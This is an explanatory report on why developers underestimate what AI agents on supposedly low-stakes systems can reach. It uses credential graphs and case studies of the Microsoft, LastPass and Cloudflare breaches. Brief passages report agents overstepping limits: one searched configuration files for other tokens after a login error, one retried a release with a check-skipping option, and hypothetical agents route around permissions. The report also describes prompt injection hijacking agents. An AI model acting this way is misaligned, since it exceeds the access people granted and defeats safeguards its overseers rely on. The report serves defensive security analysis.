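# Why developers misjudge the blast radius of AI agents on supposedly low-stakes systems

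## What blast radius means and why a system's label can understate it

In computer security, the blast radius of a system, an account or an AI agent is everything that could be damaged, disclosed or altered if it went wrong. People estimate it, often without using the term, whenever they decide how much freedom to give software. Suppose a developer wants an AI agent to reorganise the pages on a company's documentation server. The agent keeps asking for permission to run commands, so the developer turns the prompts off. The developer reasons that the server holds nothing important and that the worst outcome would be an afternoon spent restoring some manuals.

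This developer is not unusual. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and over time many stop reading closely what they approve. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on most plans would start in a mode where a second model, rather than the user, decides whether to allow the riskier actions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is more cautious and tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. But the developer could read that advice and change nothing, because reorganising manuals is a low-risk task. The risk of doing it on this server depends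 on what else an agent could reach from there.

### Agents, credentials and environments

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, such as a command line or a company's software interfaces. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in a reply to a US government inquiry into agent security that the term has no settled definition. The common feature it identified is that agents decide which actions to take and then take them.

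An agent normally needs a credential to act on another system. This is a password, key or token that proves who or what is asking for access. The credential may belong to a service account, which BYU–Hawaii's *Service Account Standards* describe as an account used by a system or application instead of a person. But *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a study of practitioners' worries about agents, found that agents in large companies usually run under the account of whoever created them. A healthcare governance specialist in the study described how an employee with access to patient records builds an agent and shares it with colleagues who lack that access, who can then get at the records through the agent. On the documentation server, an agent that a senior engineer started may have all of that engineer's permissions.

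Companies also divide their systems into environments. Production is the set of systems that customers depend on. A test environment is a separate set, often a rough copy of production, where engineers try out changes. People treat test systems as expendable, and they are right to as long as nothing there holds a credential that production accepts.

The first system or account that an intruder or a misbehaving agent controls is its foothold. Moving from there to other systems is called lateral movement. MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques includes under that heading both break-ins with the intruder's own tools and logins with legitimate credentials, which may be harder to notice. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (Powell, 2019) models the second kind as a chain in which the intruder takes a credential from one system, uses it to log in to the next, finds another credential there,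 and repeats the process.

### Declared criticality and reachable consequence

Owners usually rank a machine's importance by what the organisation would lose if that machine failed or leaked its contents. For a host h, this is the declared criticality c(h), the harm from losing h alone.

Reachable consequence, written C(h), takes in the host's connections. Draw every system as a point, and draw an arrow from u to v whenever control of u supplies the means to control v. In Powell's version of this graph, an arrow means that a credential available on u gives administrator rights on v. Arrows join into paths, so an arrow from u to v and another from v to w put w within reach of u. Let R(h) be the set of all systems that such paths reach from h, including h itself. Then:

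C(h) = the largest c(x) over every system x in R(h)

Since h belongs to R(h), C(h) is never smaller than c(h). It can be much larger, as an example with three machines shows. Harm is scored from 0 to 10. A documentation server, D, holds manuals; a build server, B, turns source code into finished software; and a customer database, P, runs in production. D stores a token for B because the reference pages update after every build, and whoever issued the token gave it administrator rights to save time. B stores a key for P because some new releases change the database's structure.

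| System | c | Systems within reach | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation server (D) | 1 | D, B, P | 10 |
| Build server (B) | 3 | B, P | 10 |
| Customer database (P) | 10 | P | 10 |

The developer was right that the manuals are worth a 1, but whoever controls D is two steps from the customer database. If an administrator replaces the token with one that can only fetch finished pages, C(D) falls from 10 to 1, even though the manuals and the server's label stay the same.

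When an administrator logs in to D from a well-guarded workstation, the login creates an arrow from the workstation to D. It can also create arrows that few people would guess, from D to whatever the administrator controls. Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* explains that several common kinds of login leave the visitor's credentials on the destination machine, where an intruder can steal them. In the article's example, hundreds of employees log in to a shared server. Two of them administer workstations used by people who administer the company's most valuable system. An intruder on the server therefore has two routes to that system, and a list of assets ordered by business function would show neither.

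Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* states the same observation as a rule. Anything that controls an object is a security dependency of that object, and every dependency must be at least as trustworthy as the object. In the notation above, C(h) determines how much protection a host needs, and c(h) only sets a minimum.

Owners understandably still work from c(h), because they can judge it from what they know about their own machine, whereas C(h) depends on facts spread across several teams. Microsoft's *How InfoSec Security Controls Create Vulnerability* lists some dependencies that are easy to overlook: a file server whose scripts run at every login, a printer that causes computers to install its drivers, and a security scanner with administrator rights on every host. A reused password adds an arrow that no inventory records, and the graph changes as people log in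 and out.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines an agent's blast radius as what one mistake or compromise can reach before the next authorisation decision. Credentials, file permissions, network routes and any service that will act on the agent's behalf set that limit. A warning in the agent's instructions changes none of these. If the build server had to get a person's approval before each change to the database, that authorisation decision would stop the path from D at B. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes a similar measure, which counts all the resources an agent can reach in a graph of permissions.

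C(h) measures the worst case, so it ignores how likely or difficult each step is. It counts only the largest single loss, so ten moderate losses count the same as one. It also treats control as all or nothing, although a read-only credential may expose a database without letting anyone delete it. High values of C(h) may also be uncommon. In the corporate network that Powell mapped, most systems led to few others or none, at least through local administrator accounts. A small minority gave wide access, and many of those looked unremarkable individually. A developer there who assumed that a given system led to only a handful of others would usually have been right, but would have had little way to tell when the assumption was wrong. Even when it was right, those few systems could have included a valuable one.

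### The containment assumption

The decision about the documentation server rests on the containment assumption, the general belief that when an intruder or a misbehaving agent takes over a system its owner labels non-critical, the harm usually stays in that system. This is an empirical claim, and incidents can have three outcomes that are relevant to it.

- **Contained:** the harm stayed within the system or environment where it began.
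- **Spread within one organisation:** the harm reached other systems belonging to the same owner.
- **Spread to others:** the harm reached customers, suppliers or other outside parties.

Where the harm fell determines the category of an incident. If an intruder moves between test machines and damages only those, the incident is contained, even if the logs look alarming.

A large, representative set of incidents on low-ranked systems would support the assumption if most of those incidents spread no further. So would maps of real networks in which C(h) seldom exceeds c(h) for such systems. Frequent lateral movement from low-ranked footholds would count against it, as would evidence that owners' rankings are poor predictors of where serious incidents start. Individual breach reports are weaker evidence than they seem. One disastrous case shows that the assumption doesn't always hold, but it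 could still usually hold. Even many such cases can't establish how often it fails, because the incidents that become public are not a random sample.

When an incident stays contained, the harm may have stopped because no path led to other systems, because defenders noticed in time, or because the intruder lost interest. Only the first reason shows that the low-stakes label was safe to rely on.

Even if the developer is right that trouble usually stays contained, that might not justify the choice. Let p be the chance that trouble on h spreads, and suppose pessimistically that it then causes the worst reachable loss. The expected harm of an incident is (1 − p) × c(h) + p × C(h). If restoring the manuals costs $10,000, a ruined customer database costs $10 million and p is 2%, the expected harm is $209,800, about 21 times what the label suggests, even though 98 in 100 incidents don't spread.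 The figures are invented, but they show why an agent may be unsafe to leave unsupervised even on a system where incidents are usually contained. Permission tiers, the levels that set what an agent may do alone, should therefore be based on more than a label.

### How an agent differs from a script

Companies have run unattended software on unimportant servers for decades. A fixed script that rebuilds the index on D every night may have access to the same administrator token as the agent, but it will not use the token unless it contains an instruction to do so. A bug in the script, such as a deletion command with the wrong folder name, can still do great damage, but someone can read the script beforehand and list the systems it touches. An intruder who takes over D is not limited to those systems, so C(D) is a good description of what the intruder could reach but a poor guide to how the script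 itself could fail.

An agent on D is closer to the intruder in this respect. It receives a goal and chooses its own steps, and it may use any credential it can read, whatever the credential was meant for. When one route fails, it may try another. In one entry in Anthropic's internal log of such behaviour, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. In another, a safety check stopped a software release and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. These entries show that agents sometimes do this, but the log does not include a rate.

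Agents can find some routes that nobody has mapped. Anthropic's reply to the government describes a hypothetical agent that has no access to email but passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. Another agent, barred from the personnel system, works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters in shared storage. Both agents stay within their permissions. A graph that has arrows only for logins would miss both paths, so even the C(h) an administrator calculates from it can be too low.

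### Hijacked agents and mistaken agents

An agent can cause harm because an attacker has hijacked it, or without any attacker involved. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes between risks from hostile data and harmful actions that a model takes without hostile input. Anthropic divides the causes more finely. In prompt injection, someone hijacks the agent by planting instructions in a file or web page that it reads. An agent can also cause harm by mistake, either because it is overeager and pursues the user's goal by means the user would have refused, or because it misjudges the blast radius and treats a shared resource as a test one. Anthropic also lists models that pursue goals of their own, which it said it did not currently see in practice.

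An attacker who hijacks an agent gains its permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates this with an invented company whose purchasing agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The activity logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. Such an attacker is looking for the most valuable system within reach, so C(h) describes the aim fairly well.

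A mistaken agent has no such aim and follows whichever connections seem useful for its task. Most tasks on a documentation server give it no reason to go near a customer database, so its typical accident should fall well short of C(h). But such an accident doesn't require a break-in, and it may not trigger any alarms. Anthropic notes that NIST's guidance defines a security incident as something that happens "without lawful authority", so damage done by an agent with valid permissions arguably doesn't count as one. An older Microsoft distinction separates accidental "Murphy" risks from intentional "Satan" risks. Microsoft observes that organisations choose their controls well against Murphy risks but need to think differently about Satan risks. An agent that searches for another way in after being refused access fits neither category comfortably, because it means no harm, but a defence that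 relies on accidents being aimless will not stop it.

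## Microsoft's forgotten test account, 2023–2024

In late November 2023, hackers whom the US and UK governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service guessed the password of an old test account at Microsoft. By the time Microsoft noticed the intrusion on 12 January 2024, they had copied email from some of the company's most senior people. The route from the test account to the email followed the same pattern as the one from the documentation server to the customer database in the earlier example.

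In its first notice, on 19 January, Microsoft (2024) said the group, which it calls Midnight Blizzard, got in through an account in a "legacy non-production test tenant". A tenant is a directory in Microsoft's cloud that holds an organisation's users, applications and permissions. Microsoft has one for its corporate systems, including employees' email, and many others for purposes such as testing. From the test tenant, the group reached a very small percentage of corporate email accounts, including those of senior leaders and of cybersecurity and legal staff. It seems to have started by looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard.

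### How a test account led to executives' email

In *Microsoft Executives Hacked* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier asked how a test account could have access to executives' email, and why it had no second login check. Microsoft answered most of this in a longer explanation on 25 January. The test account lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from a phone. Once inside the test tenant, the group took over an old test application with "elevated access to the Microsoft corporate environment", then used the application's rights to open mailboxes.

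The two tenants were separate directories, each with its own users, but the application had rights in the corporate tenant. Anyone who controlled it could use those rights from the test side. An engineer who checked only whether test users could log in to corporate email might well have missed this connection. In the previous section's notation, one arrow ran from the test account to the application and another from the application to the corporate tenant, so C(h) for the test account was at least as high as the harm from losing the executives' mailboxes.

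Microsoft did not name the application or explain why it had so much access. Andy Robbins, who helped create a widely used tool for mapping attack paths of this kind, offered an interpretation in The Stack, a technology news site. He thought an administrator of the corporate tenant had at some point granted the application very high privileges there. He inferred from what the group did next that these privileges were probably enough to take over the whole tenant. Robbins acknowledged that this was informed speculation. If he was right, the group could have done much more damage than stealing some email.

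His reading would also explain how such a link can go unnoticed. An administrator created it in the corporate tenant, but the weak account that exposed it was in the test tenant. The people running the test tenant may not have known what the application could do elsewhere, and the corporate administrator may not have known how poorly the test tenant protected it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, complained in the same article that Microsoft's identity system makes it hard for administrators to see these relationships. Stamos then worked for a Microsoft competitor, but his complaint fits what happened.

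### Why an application's rights outlive its project

The test application got its access through OAuth, a standard that lets an application use someone's data without knowing their password. If an employee wants a scheduling tool to read their calendar, they approve the request, and the calendar service issues the tool a token, a credential that works only for what they approved. An administrator can also approve access for everyone in a company, and the application can then act in its own name with nobody logged in. A video-conferencing system may need this kind of access to handle invitations, but Microsoft warned that a badly configured one can end up with access to every mailbox in the organisation.

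The permission belongs to the application, so it doesn't lapse when the engineer who asked for it changes a password or moves to another team. Companies usually close people's accounts when they leave, but they may have no similar step for when a project ends. The engineers stop using the application, and it keeps the permission until somebody revokes it.

Idle applications tend to keep their access because they cause no complaints, while removing it might break something that still depends on it. The person reviewing the list often can't tell whether it would. Microsoft faced this problem on a larger scale after the breach, when it promised to apply its current security standards to its older systems immediately and warned that this would probably disrupt existing business processes. Before the breach, Microsoft would have had to weigh definite disruption against a risk that nobody had measured.

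Test applications are especially prone to having more access than they need. An engineer trying something out may ask for broad access to avoid working out which permissions the experiment needs, expecting to delete everything afterwards. Whether that happened at Microsoft isn't public, but the company did tell customers that identities often have more privilege than they require, and advised them to look hardest at the privileges of identities that are unknown or no longer in use.

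Stamos also objected to the word "legacy", calling it a dodge because the system had been set up for production access until a couple of weeks earlier. A reader of Schneier's blog argued that an account with that kind of access was a production administrator's account, whatever anyone believed it to be. Microsoft's own rule about security dependencies, which also underlies its administrative tier model, supports this view. It would have required the company to guard the test application, and every account that could take it over, as carefully as the mailboxes.

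### From stolen email to source code and federal agencies

Microsoft said in its January notice that it had found no evidence that the group had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. The same day, it told the US financial regulator that the incident had not materially affected its operations, in a filing reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024).

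Microsoft (2024) reported that by March the group was using information from the stolen email to get into other systems, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems. The group was also trying to use credentials that customers and Microsoft had sent each other in the stolen messages. It had increased some parts of the attack, including password guessing, as much as tenfold between January and February. Microsoft still had no evidence that the group had compromised any Microsoft-hosted customer-facing system.

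The mailboxes therefore led to other systems, by routes that no list of permissions would show. When a customer emails a password to a supplier, the security of the customer's system comes to depend on the supplier's mailbox. The customer may have guarded that system carefully, and probably had no idea that its safety also depended on a test account at Microsoft.

US government agencies were among these customers. On 11 April 2024 CISA (2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made public an emergency directive to federal civilian agencies. The full text, CISA's *ED 24-02*, called the theft of agencies' correspondence with Microsoft "a grave and unacceptable risk". Every affected agency had to work out what the stolen messages contained. Agencies that knew or suspected that the emails had exposed their credentials had to replace those credentials immediately. By 30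 April they also had to check their logs for misuse and deactivate any associated applications they no longer needed, the kind of leftover that had let the group into Microsoft's corporate email.

The effects reached beyond the federal government. Bloomberg Law's *More Microsoft Customers Learn Russian Hackers Saw Their Emails* (2024) reported in late June that Microsoft was still telling more customers about stolen emails. According to Fortune (2024), the breach also exposed more than a dozen Texas state agencies and public universities. CISA closed the directive in January 2026, partly because it had achieved its objectives, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site.

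Under the categories set out earlier, this incident spread to other organisations. A researcher working from the January notice alone would have classified it as spread within one organisation, because the notice mentioned only harm to Microsoft. Researchers who compile incidents from companies' first statements will probably make the same mistake elsewhere, which would make containment look more common than it is.

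### How many forgotten applications and tenants Microsoft found

Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, the month the intrusion began, and expanded it in May 2024. In *Security above all else*, Microsoft committed to removing all unused, aged or legacy systems and to closing every route by which an intruder could use an identity to move between tenants.

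Microsoft published the first counts in its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). Later figures appeared in *Securing our future* (2025), in Microsoft's summary of its November 2025 report, and in *Securing our future* (2026). The last column of the table gives Microsoft's measure of how far it has confined credentials to their own tenant or environment. Dashes mark figures that the updates omit.

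| Date | Unused applications removed | Inactive tenants removed | Credentials confined |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 730,000 | 5.75 million | – |
| April 2025 | – | 6.3 million in total | about 94% |
| November 2025 | a further 83,000 | a further 560,000 | about 98% |
| July 2026 | 1.4 million | – | 98.7% |

The figures in the updates are hard to combine. If the 560,000 tenants reported in November 2025 were in addition to the April total, Microsoft had removed almost 6.9 million by then. The 1.4 million applications may be a running total or may cover a shorter period.

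Tenants can accumulate on this scale partly because they are easy to create. Microsoft tells customers that, unless an organisation restricts tenant creation, any employee can set up a tenant and automatically becomes its most powerful administrator. The organisation may not know the tenant exists.

Many of the tenants in these totals may have been empty, and many of the applications may have had no rights outside the tenant where someone created them, so the totals don't show how many links were dangerous. But Midnight Blizzard needed only one dangerous link, and there could have been many even if they were very rare. If one in 10,000 of the first 730,000 applications (an invented rate) had held rights like the test application's, there would have been 73 such routes into the corporate environment.

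The credential figures are more relevant here, because a credential that works across a boundary gives access from one environment to another. About 6% remained to be dealt with in April 2025, and 1.3% in July 2026. Microsoft doesn't publish the number of credentials behind these percentages. By September 2024 it had applied isolation controls to more than 110,000 certificate registrations, so if the percentages refer to a group at least that large, 1.3% would be over 1,400.

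Microsoft is much larger and older than most companies, so few others will have this many leftovers. It also has far more people to look for them. By April 2025 it had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers, working full time for 11 months, into the Secure Future Initiative as a whole. A smaller company may know less about the forgotten applications it does have.

### Would current policy have prevented it?

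Microsoft's main defense was that its rules had already improved. In January 2024, it wrote that if the same team deployed the tenant today, mandatory policy would ensure that multifactor authentication and other protections were on, which would better protect against such attacks.

This is a reasonable answer to the missing login check. Midnight Blizzard got in by guessing a password, which would not have been enough if the account had required a second check. The group might then have given up on that account or found another way in. It has used stolen credentials and attacks through suppliers in other operations, so a stronger login would have made this intrusion harder but not impossible.

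The reply does much less about the forgotten permission. Multifactor authentication lowers the chance that someone gains a foothold in the test tenant, but it leaves C(h) unchanged because the application can still reach the corporate tenant. It would not restrain anyone already logged in legitimately, such as a careless administrator, or an AI agent that a developer had given administrator rights in the test tenant because the developer thought nothing there mattered. No agent was involved in this case, but one looking for a working credential could have found the same application.

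The word "today" is also a difficulty, because rules for new tenants don't help with one that already exists, and this tenant was a problem because it was old. Microsoft's promise to bring older systems up to current standards partly addresses this. So does a system it had introduced by September 2024, which gives employees' new test tenants secure settings and a strict limit on their lifetime. An expiry date deals with forgetting more directly than a login check does, because the tenant goes away even if nobody remembers it.

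Microsoft later treated logins and permissions as different problems. Its programme has separate objectives for removing legacy systems, controlling applications' permissions and preventing movement between tenants, and it covers multifactor authentication in another part. In November 2025, multifactor authentication covered 99.6% of the company's users and devices, while the effort to reduce highly privileged applications was 78% complete. The percentages measure different things, but they suggest that reducing applications' permissions is slower. A company can require a second login check everywhere with one policy, but before it removes an application's permissions, somebody has to find out which ones the application still needs.

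Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* describes cleaning up unused tenants as difficult and keeping such risks from quietly returning as harder. An administrator may have a good reason to grant a permission, but that reason may be gone a year later even if nobody has changed the system. By July 2026 Microsoft had concluded that it needed to check its defences continuously rather than in periodic audits.

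## LastPass's development environment, 2022

LastPass is a password manager whose customers keep passwords, payment details and private notes in an online vault, which they unlock with a master password. In August 2022 an intruder got into the company's software development environment. LastPass told customers in mid-September that it had contained the incident, but someone was copying backups of their vaults at the time.

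Unlike Microsoft's forgotten test account, LastPass's development environment had no working connection to the company's most important systems. The case is therefore a harder test of whether separating systems contains the harm.

### What LastPass announced and what later emerged

Between August and December 2022, LastPass's chief executive, Karim Toubba, published four statements on a single page, *Notice of Security Incident* (2022). The table compares them with what later emerged, mostly from the *Penalty Notice* (2025) issued by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

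| Date in 2022 | What LastPass announced | What later emerged |
|---|---|---|
| 25 August | An intruder had taken source code and technical information through one developer's account. LastPass had "achieved a state of containment". | An intruder had broken into a senior engineer's home computer on 12 August and exported the engineer's work vault on 20 August. |
| 15 September | The investigation was complete. The intruder had been active for four days, and LastPass's controls had protected customer data. | Someone was copying customer backups and continued until 22 September. |
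| 30 November | Someone had used information from the August incident to reach "certain elements" of customers' information. Passwords remained safely encrypted. | The copied backups included customers' encrypted vaults. |
| 22 December | The intruder had copied customers' details and encrypted vaults. Business customers using federated login needed to do nothing. | The intruder also had part of the key that protects federated accounts. |

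Federated login lets employees open their vaults through their employer's own login system, without a master password to remember.

The September statement, in which LastPass announced the end of its investigation, was the worst timed. Alberta OIPC, a Canadian provincial privacy regulator, recorded the dates of five database backups that the intruder copied. The latest was from 16 September, so the intruder must have copied it after the announcement.

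Toubba (2023) wrote in *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions* on 1 March that LastPass had declared the August incident closed, and only later learned that someone had used information stolen in it to choose targets and begin a second intrusion. Other organisations had relied on LastPass's early statements. UCLA Information Security's *LastPass*, for example, repeated the August advice that customers did not need to act.

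### From source code to customers' vaults

LastPass discovered the first intrusion on 11 August, when an attempt to run unauthorized commands from a developer's account set off an automatic alert. The company began a formal investigation the next day and brought in Mandiant, a security firm, a day later. Someone had taken over the developer's company laptop and used the developer's own login, which had passed the multifactor check, to get into the development environment. The intruder copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories, along with documents describing how the environment worked.

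Some of the credentials in those repositories were readable and others were encrypted. One of the encrypted ones was a key to the cloud storage where LastPass kept backups of its customer database. According to the ICO, anyone who wanted to read the backups needed three things:

- the storage key, which was in the stolen source code in encrypted form
- a decryption key to make the storage key usable, which four senior engineers kept in their work vaults
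- an access key for the cloud storage, which LastPass kept outside the source code

The stolen code supplied only the first, which was useless without the decryption key. The intruder got the other two from one of the four engineers. LastPass's staff used LastPass to store the company's own credentials, and this engineer sometimes opened the work vault on a home computer. The intruder broke into that computer through an outdated program for streaming films and music, recorded the engineer's master password, and got past the second login check. The engineer had linked the work vault to a personal one, so the same password opened both.

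The graph in the first section would not have shown this route, because each of its arrows starts from a single system and here the intruder had to combine items from two places. The development environment would have had no arrow to the backups, and its C(h) would have looked low. A better map would list the separate secrets that protect a valuable system and show where someone could find each one.

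Access to the home computer alone might not have been enough either. LastPass told the ICO that staff could reach its internal network remotely only from a company laptop, so an intruder on the home computer might have struggled to get the encrypted storage key. But the intruder already had a copy of the key, taken with the source code.

### Why separate networks did not separate the consequences

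In September, Toubba gave three reasons why the intruder could not have reached customers' vaults from the development environment. The environment was physically separate from production, with no direct connection to it, and it contained no customer data. LastPass also did not know its customers' master passwords, so it could not have leaked them. All three reasons appear to have been true. The security company Sophos, commenting on the notice at the time, called the separation of the two networks good practice.

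But the intruder did not need to enter production, because LastPass kept copies of production's data elsewhere. The December notice described the backup storage as physically separate from production too. In March 2023, Toubba was still emphasising that the intruder had reached only "non-production" environments, which was accurate, but one of them held a copy of every customer's vault. Its declared criticality should have been about as high as production's.

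The case also shows two ways for harm to spread. An intruder can use a live connection, such as an application's permission to open mailboxes, until the owner revokes the permission or disconnects the system. An intruder can also steal information and use it later, possibly against a different system, and disconnecting the original system after the theft does not prevent this.

LastPass did far more than disconnect its development environment. It destroyed the environment and spent six weeks building a new one, which was a thorough way to remove an intruder but did nothing about the copies the intruder already had. Those copies could remain useful for different lengths of time:

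- **Readable credentials** work until their owner replaces them, so a quick response can make them worthless.
- **Encrypted credentials** are useless at first but become dangerous if the intruder later finds the decryption key. They are easy to leave until last for that reason.
- **Technical documents and source code** can show an intruder which systems matter and how they fit together. An owner can't replace that knowledge as it would a password, and redesigning the systems may take years.

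Toubba did not explain which stolen information had led the intruder to the senior engineer. The ICO had no proof that the same person or group carried out both intrusions. But the second intrusion required the storage key from the first, so the two are linked even if different people carried them out.

No AI agent was involved, but the distinction matters for agents with read-only access. If someone hijacks such an agent and has it send a repository elsewhere, the developer can lose every secret in the code even if they shut the agent down within minutes. A developer may still think the agent is harmless because it can't change anything. An estimate of its blast radius should include whatever an outsider could do with the files it can read.

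### What the UK regulator penalised

The ICO fined LastPass's UK company £1,228,283 in November 2025, less than half the £2.7 million it had proposed in May. The intruder had taken readable personal data about 1,631,410 UK customers. This included email and IP addresses for all of them, telephone numbers for 248,407, names for 159,809 and physical addresses for 118,103. The intruder also took encrypted vault data for 1,216,107 UK customers.

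The regulator faulted LastPass for letting employees, including senior staff with highly confidential credentials, open their work vaults on personal devices that the company did not manage. It also faulted the company for allowing and even encouraging employees to link their work and personal vaults, so that one master password opened both. Neither failing was in the development environment. The home computer may not have appeared in any LastPass inventory, but it gave access to two of the three things that protected the backups. A developer who runs an agent on a personal laptop because the laptop holds no company data could be overlooking the same kind of access.

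The ICO accepted that stricter rules would not necessarily have stopped the intruder. Someone had taken over the software developer's laptop even though it belonged to the company. With separate passwords, the intruder would have had to wait undetected until the engineer opened the work vault directly. LastPass banned linked vaults in May 2023 and finished giving all its employees company phones at the end of 2024. When it announced the fine, the ICO (2025) advised organisations that identify such risks to restrict access to specific groups of users.

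The regulator rated the failings as low in seriousness, partly because the vaults' contents had remained encrypted and partly because it had found no evidence of material harm to customers. US investigators had reached a different view of the harm eight months earlier.

### Thefts that US investigators linked to the vaults

On 30 January 2024, thieves took about $150 million in cryptocurrency from a San Francisco resident. In the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Forfeiture* (2025), prosecutors asked a court to let the government keep about $23.6 million that agents had recovered. A colleague of the victim had stored the private keys, the codes that authorise transfers, as a secure note in an online password manager. Prosecutors did not name the product, but they described breaches in August and November 2022. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) identified it as LastPass.

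The investigators' evidence was partly circumstantial. A preliminary analysis of the colleague's devices found no sign of a break-in, and the theft resembled others in which the stolen vault data seemed the only possible source. The FBI, which was investigating the breaches, had also told the agents that thieves had used data from several customers' vaults to steal from those customers' accounts. The agents concluded that the people who attacked the password manager had also carried out the $150 million theft.

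This is the government's position in a lawsuit, and no court had ruled on it when prosecutors filed the complaint. LastPass told KrebsOnSecurity that law enforcement had not made it aware of any conclusive evidence connecting cryptocurrency thefts to its breach. The colleague's account is also puzzling, because the master password was supposedly long and unique and should have been hard to guess. Older LastPass accounts often had weaker settings for turning a password into an encryption key, which may explain how it was guessed, but the complaint does not establish that this LastPass account had them.

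The ICO wrote in November 2025 that it had seen no evidence of anyone reading the stolen vaults' contents unencrypted. But its penalty covered only individual UK customers, and the ICO relied heavily on information from LastPass. The FBI's view on whether thieves opened any vaults probably deserves more weight, because the FBI was running a criminal investigation into the breaches and had looked at individual thefts.

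If the investigators are right, the stolen vaults enabled later thefts from customers, just as the stolen source code had enabled a later theft from LastPass. Someone with a copy of a vault can keep guessing its master password for years, and changing the password afterwards doesn't affect the copy. To be safe, the customer has to replace everything stored in the vault. For cryptocurrency, that means moving the money to a new wallet.

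Even without these thefts, the incident counts as spread to others, because customers' personal data left the company in readable form. A researcher relying on LastPass's September statement would have wrongly classified it as contained, and Microsoft's first notice could have led to the same kind of error.

### What LastPass could have known in August 2022

It would be unfair to expect LastPass to have known in August that someone was already in the engineer's vault. The two intrusions began within hours of each other, and the ICO accepted that this had limited the company's ability to prevent the second. The intruder also imitated the engineer's normal activity well enough that Amazon's monitoring raised no alert until 15 October. According to Computer Weekly, LastPass later said that the two incidents involved different tactics, which would have made them harder to connect.

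LastPass knew, or could have found out, that the stolen repositories contained an encrypted key to customers' backups. It first replaced the exposed credentials that were readable, and between 16 and 18 August it replaced the access keys for its cloud storage. It left the encrypted key until later in the rebuild because it believed the key needed to decrypt it was safe in the four engineers' vaults. But LastPass's policy allowed those engineers to open their vaults on computers the company did not control. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had warned in 2019 that work passwords should not be accessible from a home vault.

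LastPass also could not determine how the intruder had got into the developer's laptop or everything they had done. The intruder had tampered with evidence on the laptop, and a scheduled upgrade had coincided with the intrusion. In September, Toubba acknowledged that the company did not know how the intruder had got in, but still described the activity as limited to four days. Because some of the evidence was missing, "no evidence" of further access was a weaker reassurance than customers probably realised.

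In August, LastPass could reasonably have said that it had removed the intruder from its development environment, but it had much less basis for saying that it had contained the consequences. A more careful statement would have been that the intruder had an encrypted key to customer backups, and that the backups were safe only if nobody had compromised any of four engineers' vaults. LastPass could have worked this out without knowing that a vault was already compromised, and it would have been a good reason to check the engineers' devices.

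LastPass later mishandled Amazon's alert, a mistake that is harder to excuse but probably mattered less. When the alert arrived on 15 October, LastPass's security team sent it to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff at GoTo, LastPass's sister company. Because it was unclear who should investigate, the security team did not learn what was happening until 2 November, 18 days after the alert. The intruder had finished copying the vaults by October, so with a faster response LastPass could have warned customers earlier but could not have prevented the theft.

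Replacing the storage key in August might not have prevented the theft either. On 20 August, after LastPass had changed the access keys, the intruder exported the engineer's vault again and presumably got the new ones. If the storage key had also been replaced, the intruder would have had to find a copy of the new one without access to the old development environment. That might have stopped the theft, but it might only have delayed it, because the intruder was already using the account of someone LastPass trusted with its most sensitive keys.

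## Two intrusions that were largely contained: Cloudflare in 2023 and MITRE in 2024

At Microsoft and LastPass, an intruder who began in a non-production system obtained some of the most sensitive information the company held. Intruders at Cloudflare and MITRE also looked for a way further in but, as far as either organisation has reported, did not find one. Cloudflare runs a global network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. MITRE, the non-profit that publishes the catalogue of attackers' techniques mentioned earlier, also runs research centres for the US government.

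Both victims believed a foreign state was behind the intrusion, and both recorded the intruder's failed attempts to get further. Those attempts are useful evidence because an intruder who never tries to leave the first system doesn't test the barriers around it.

### Four credentials that Cloudflare believed were unused

The Cloudflare intrusion began at a supplier, as another would in 2025. Cloudflare's employees log in through Okta, and in October 2023 someone broke into Okta's customer support records. A Cloudflare employee had filed a support ticket containing a session token, which proves that its holder has already logged in. On 18 October the intruder used the token to get into Cloudflare's Okta account. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) reported in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that Cloudflare's security team noticed the attack more than a day before Okta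 warned them, and contained it before the intruder could secure a way back in.

But the Okta breach had also exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Okta said it had advised customers on 19 October to replace theirs, according to TechTarget's *Cloudflare discloses breach related to stolen Okta data*. Cloudflare meant to replace them all but missed four because staff wrongly believed they were unused, according to Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*. Three of the four gave access to Cloudflare's wiki, bug tracker and source code system, which all run on Atlassian software.

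| Credential | What it gave access to |
|---|---|
| Token for Moveworks, an AI company | Remote entry to the Atlassian systems |
| Service account for Smartsheet, a collaboration tool | Administrator rights in the bug tracker |
| Service account for the source code system | Source code |
| Service account for a cloud environment | The systems behind Cloudflare's app marketplace |

The mistake is strange because unused credentials are the easiest to delete. If staff had deleted the four, they would either have lost nothing or soon found out that something still needed them. Cloudflare did not reply to TechTarget's request for comment before publication, so it remained unclear why staff had thought the credentials were unused.

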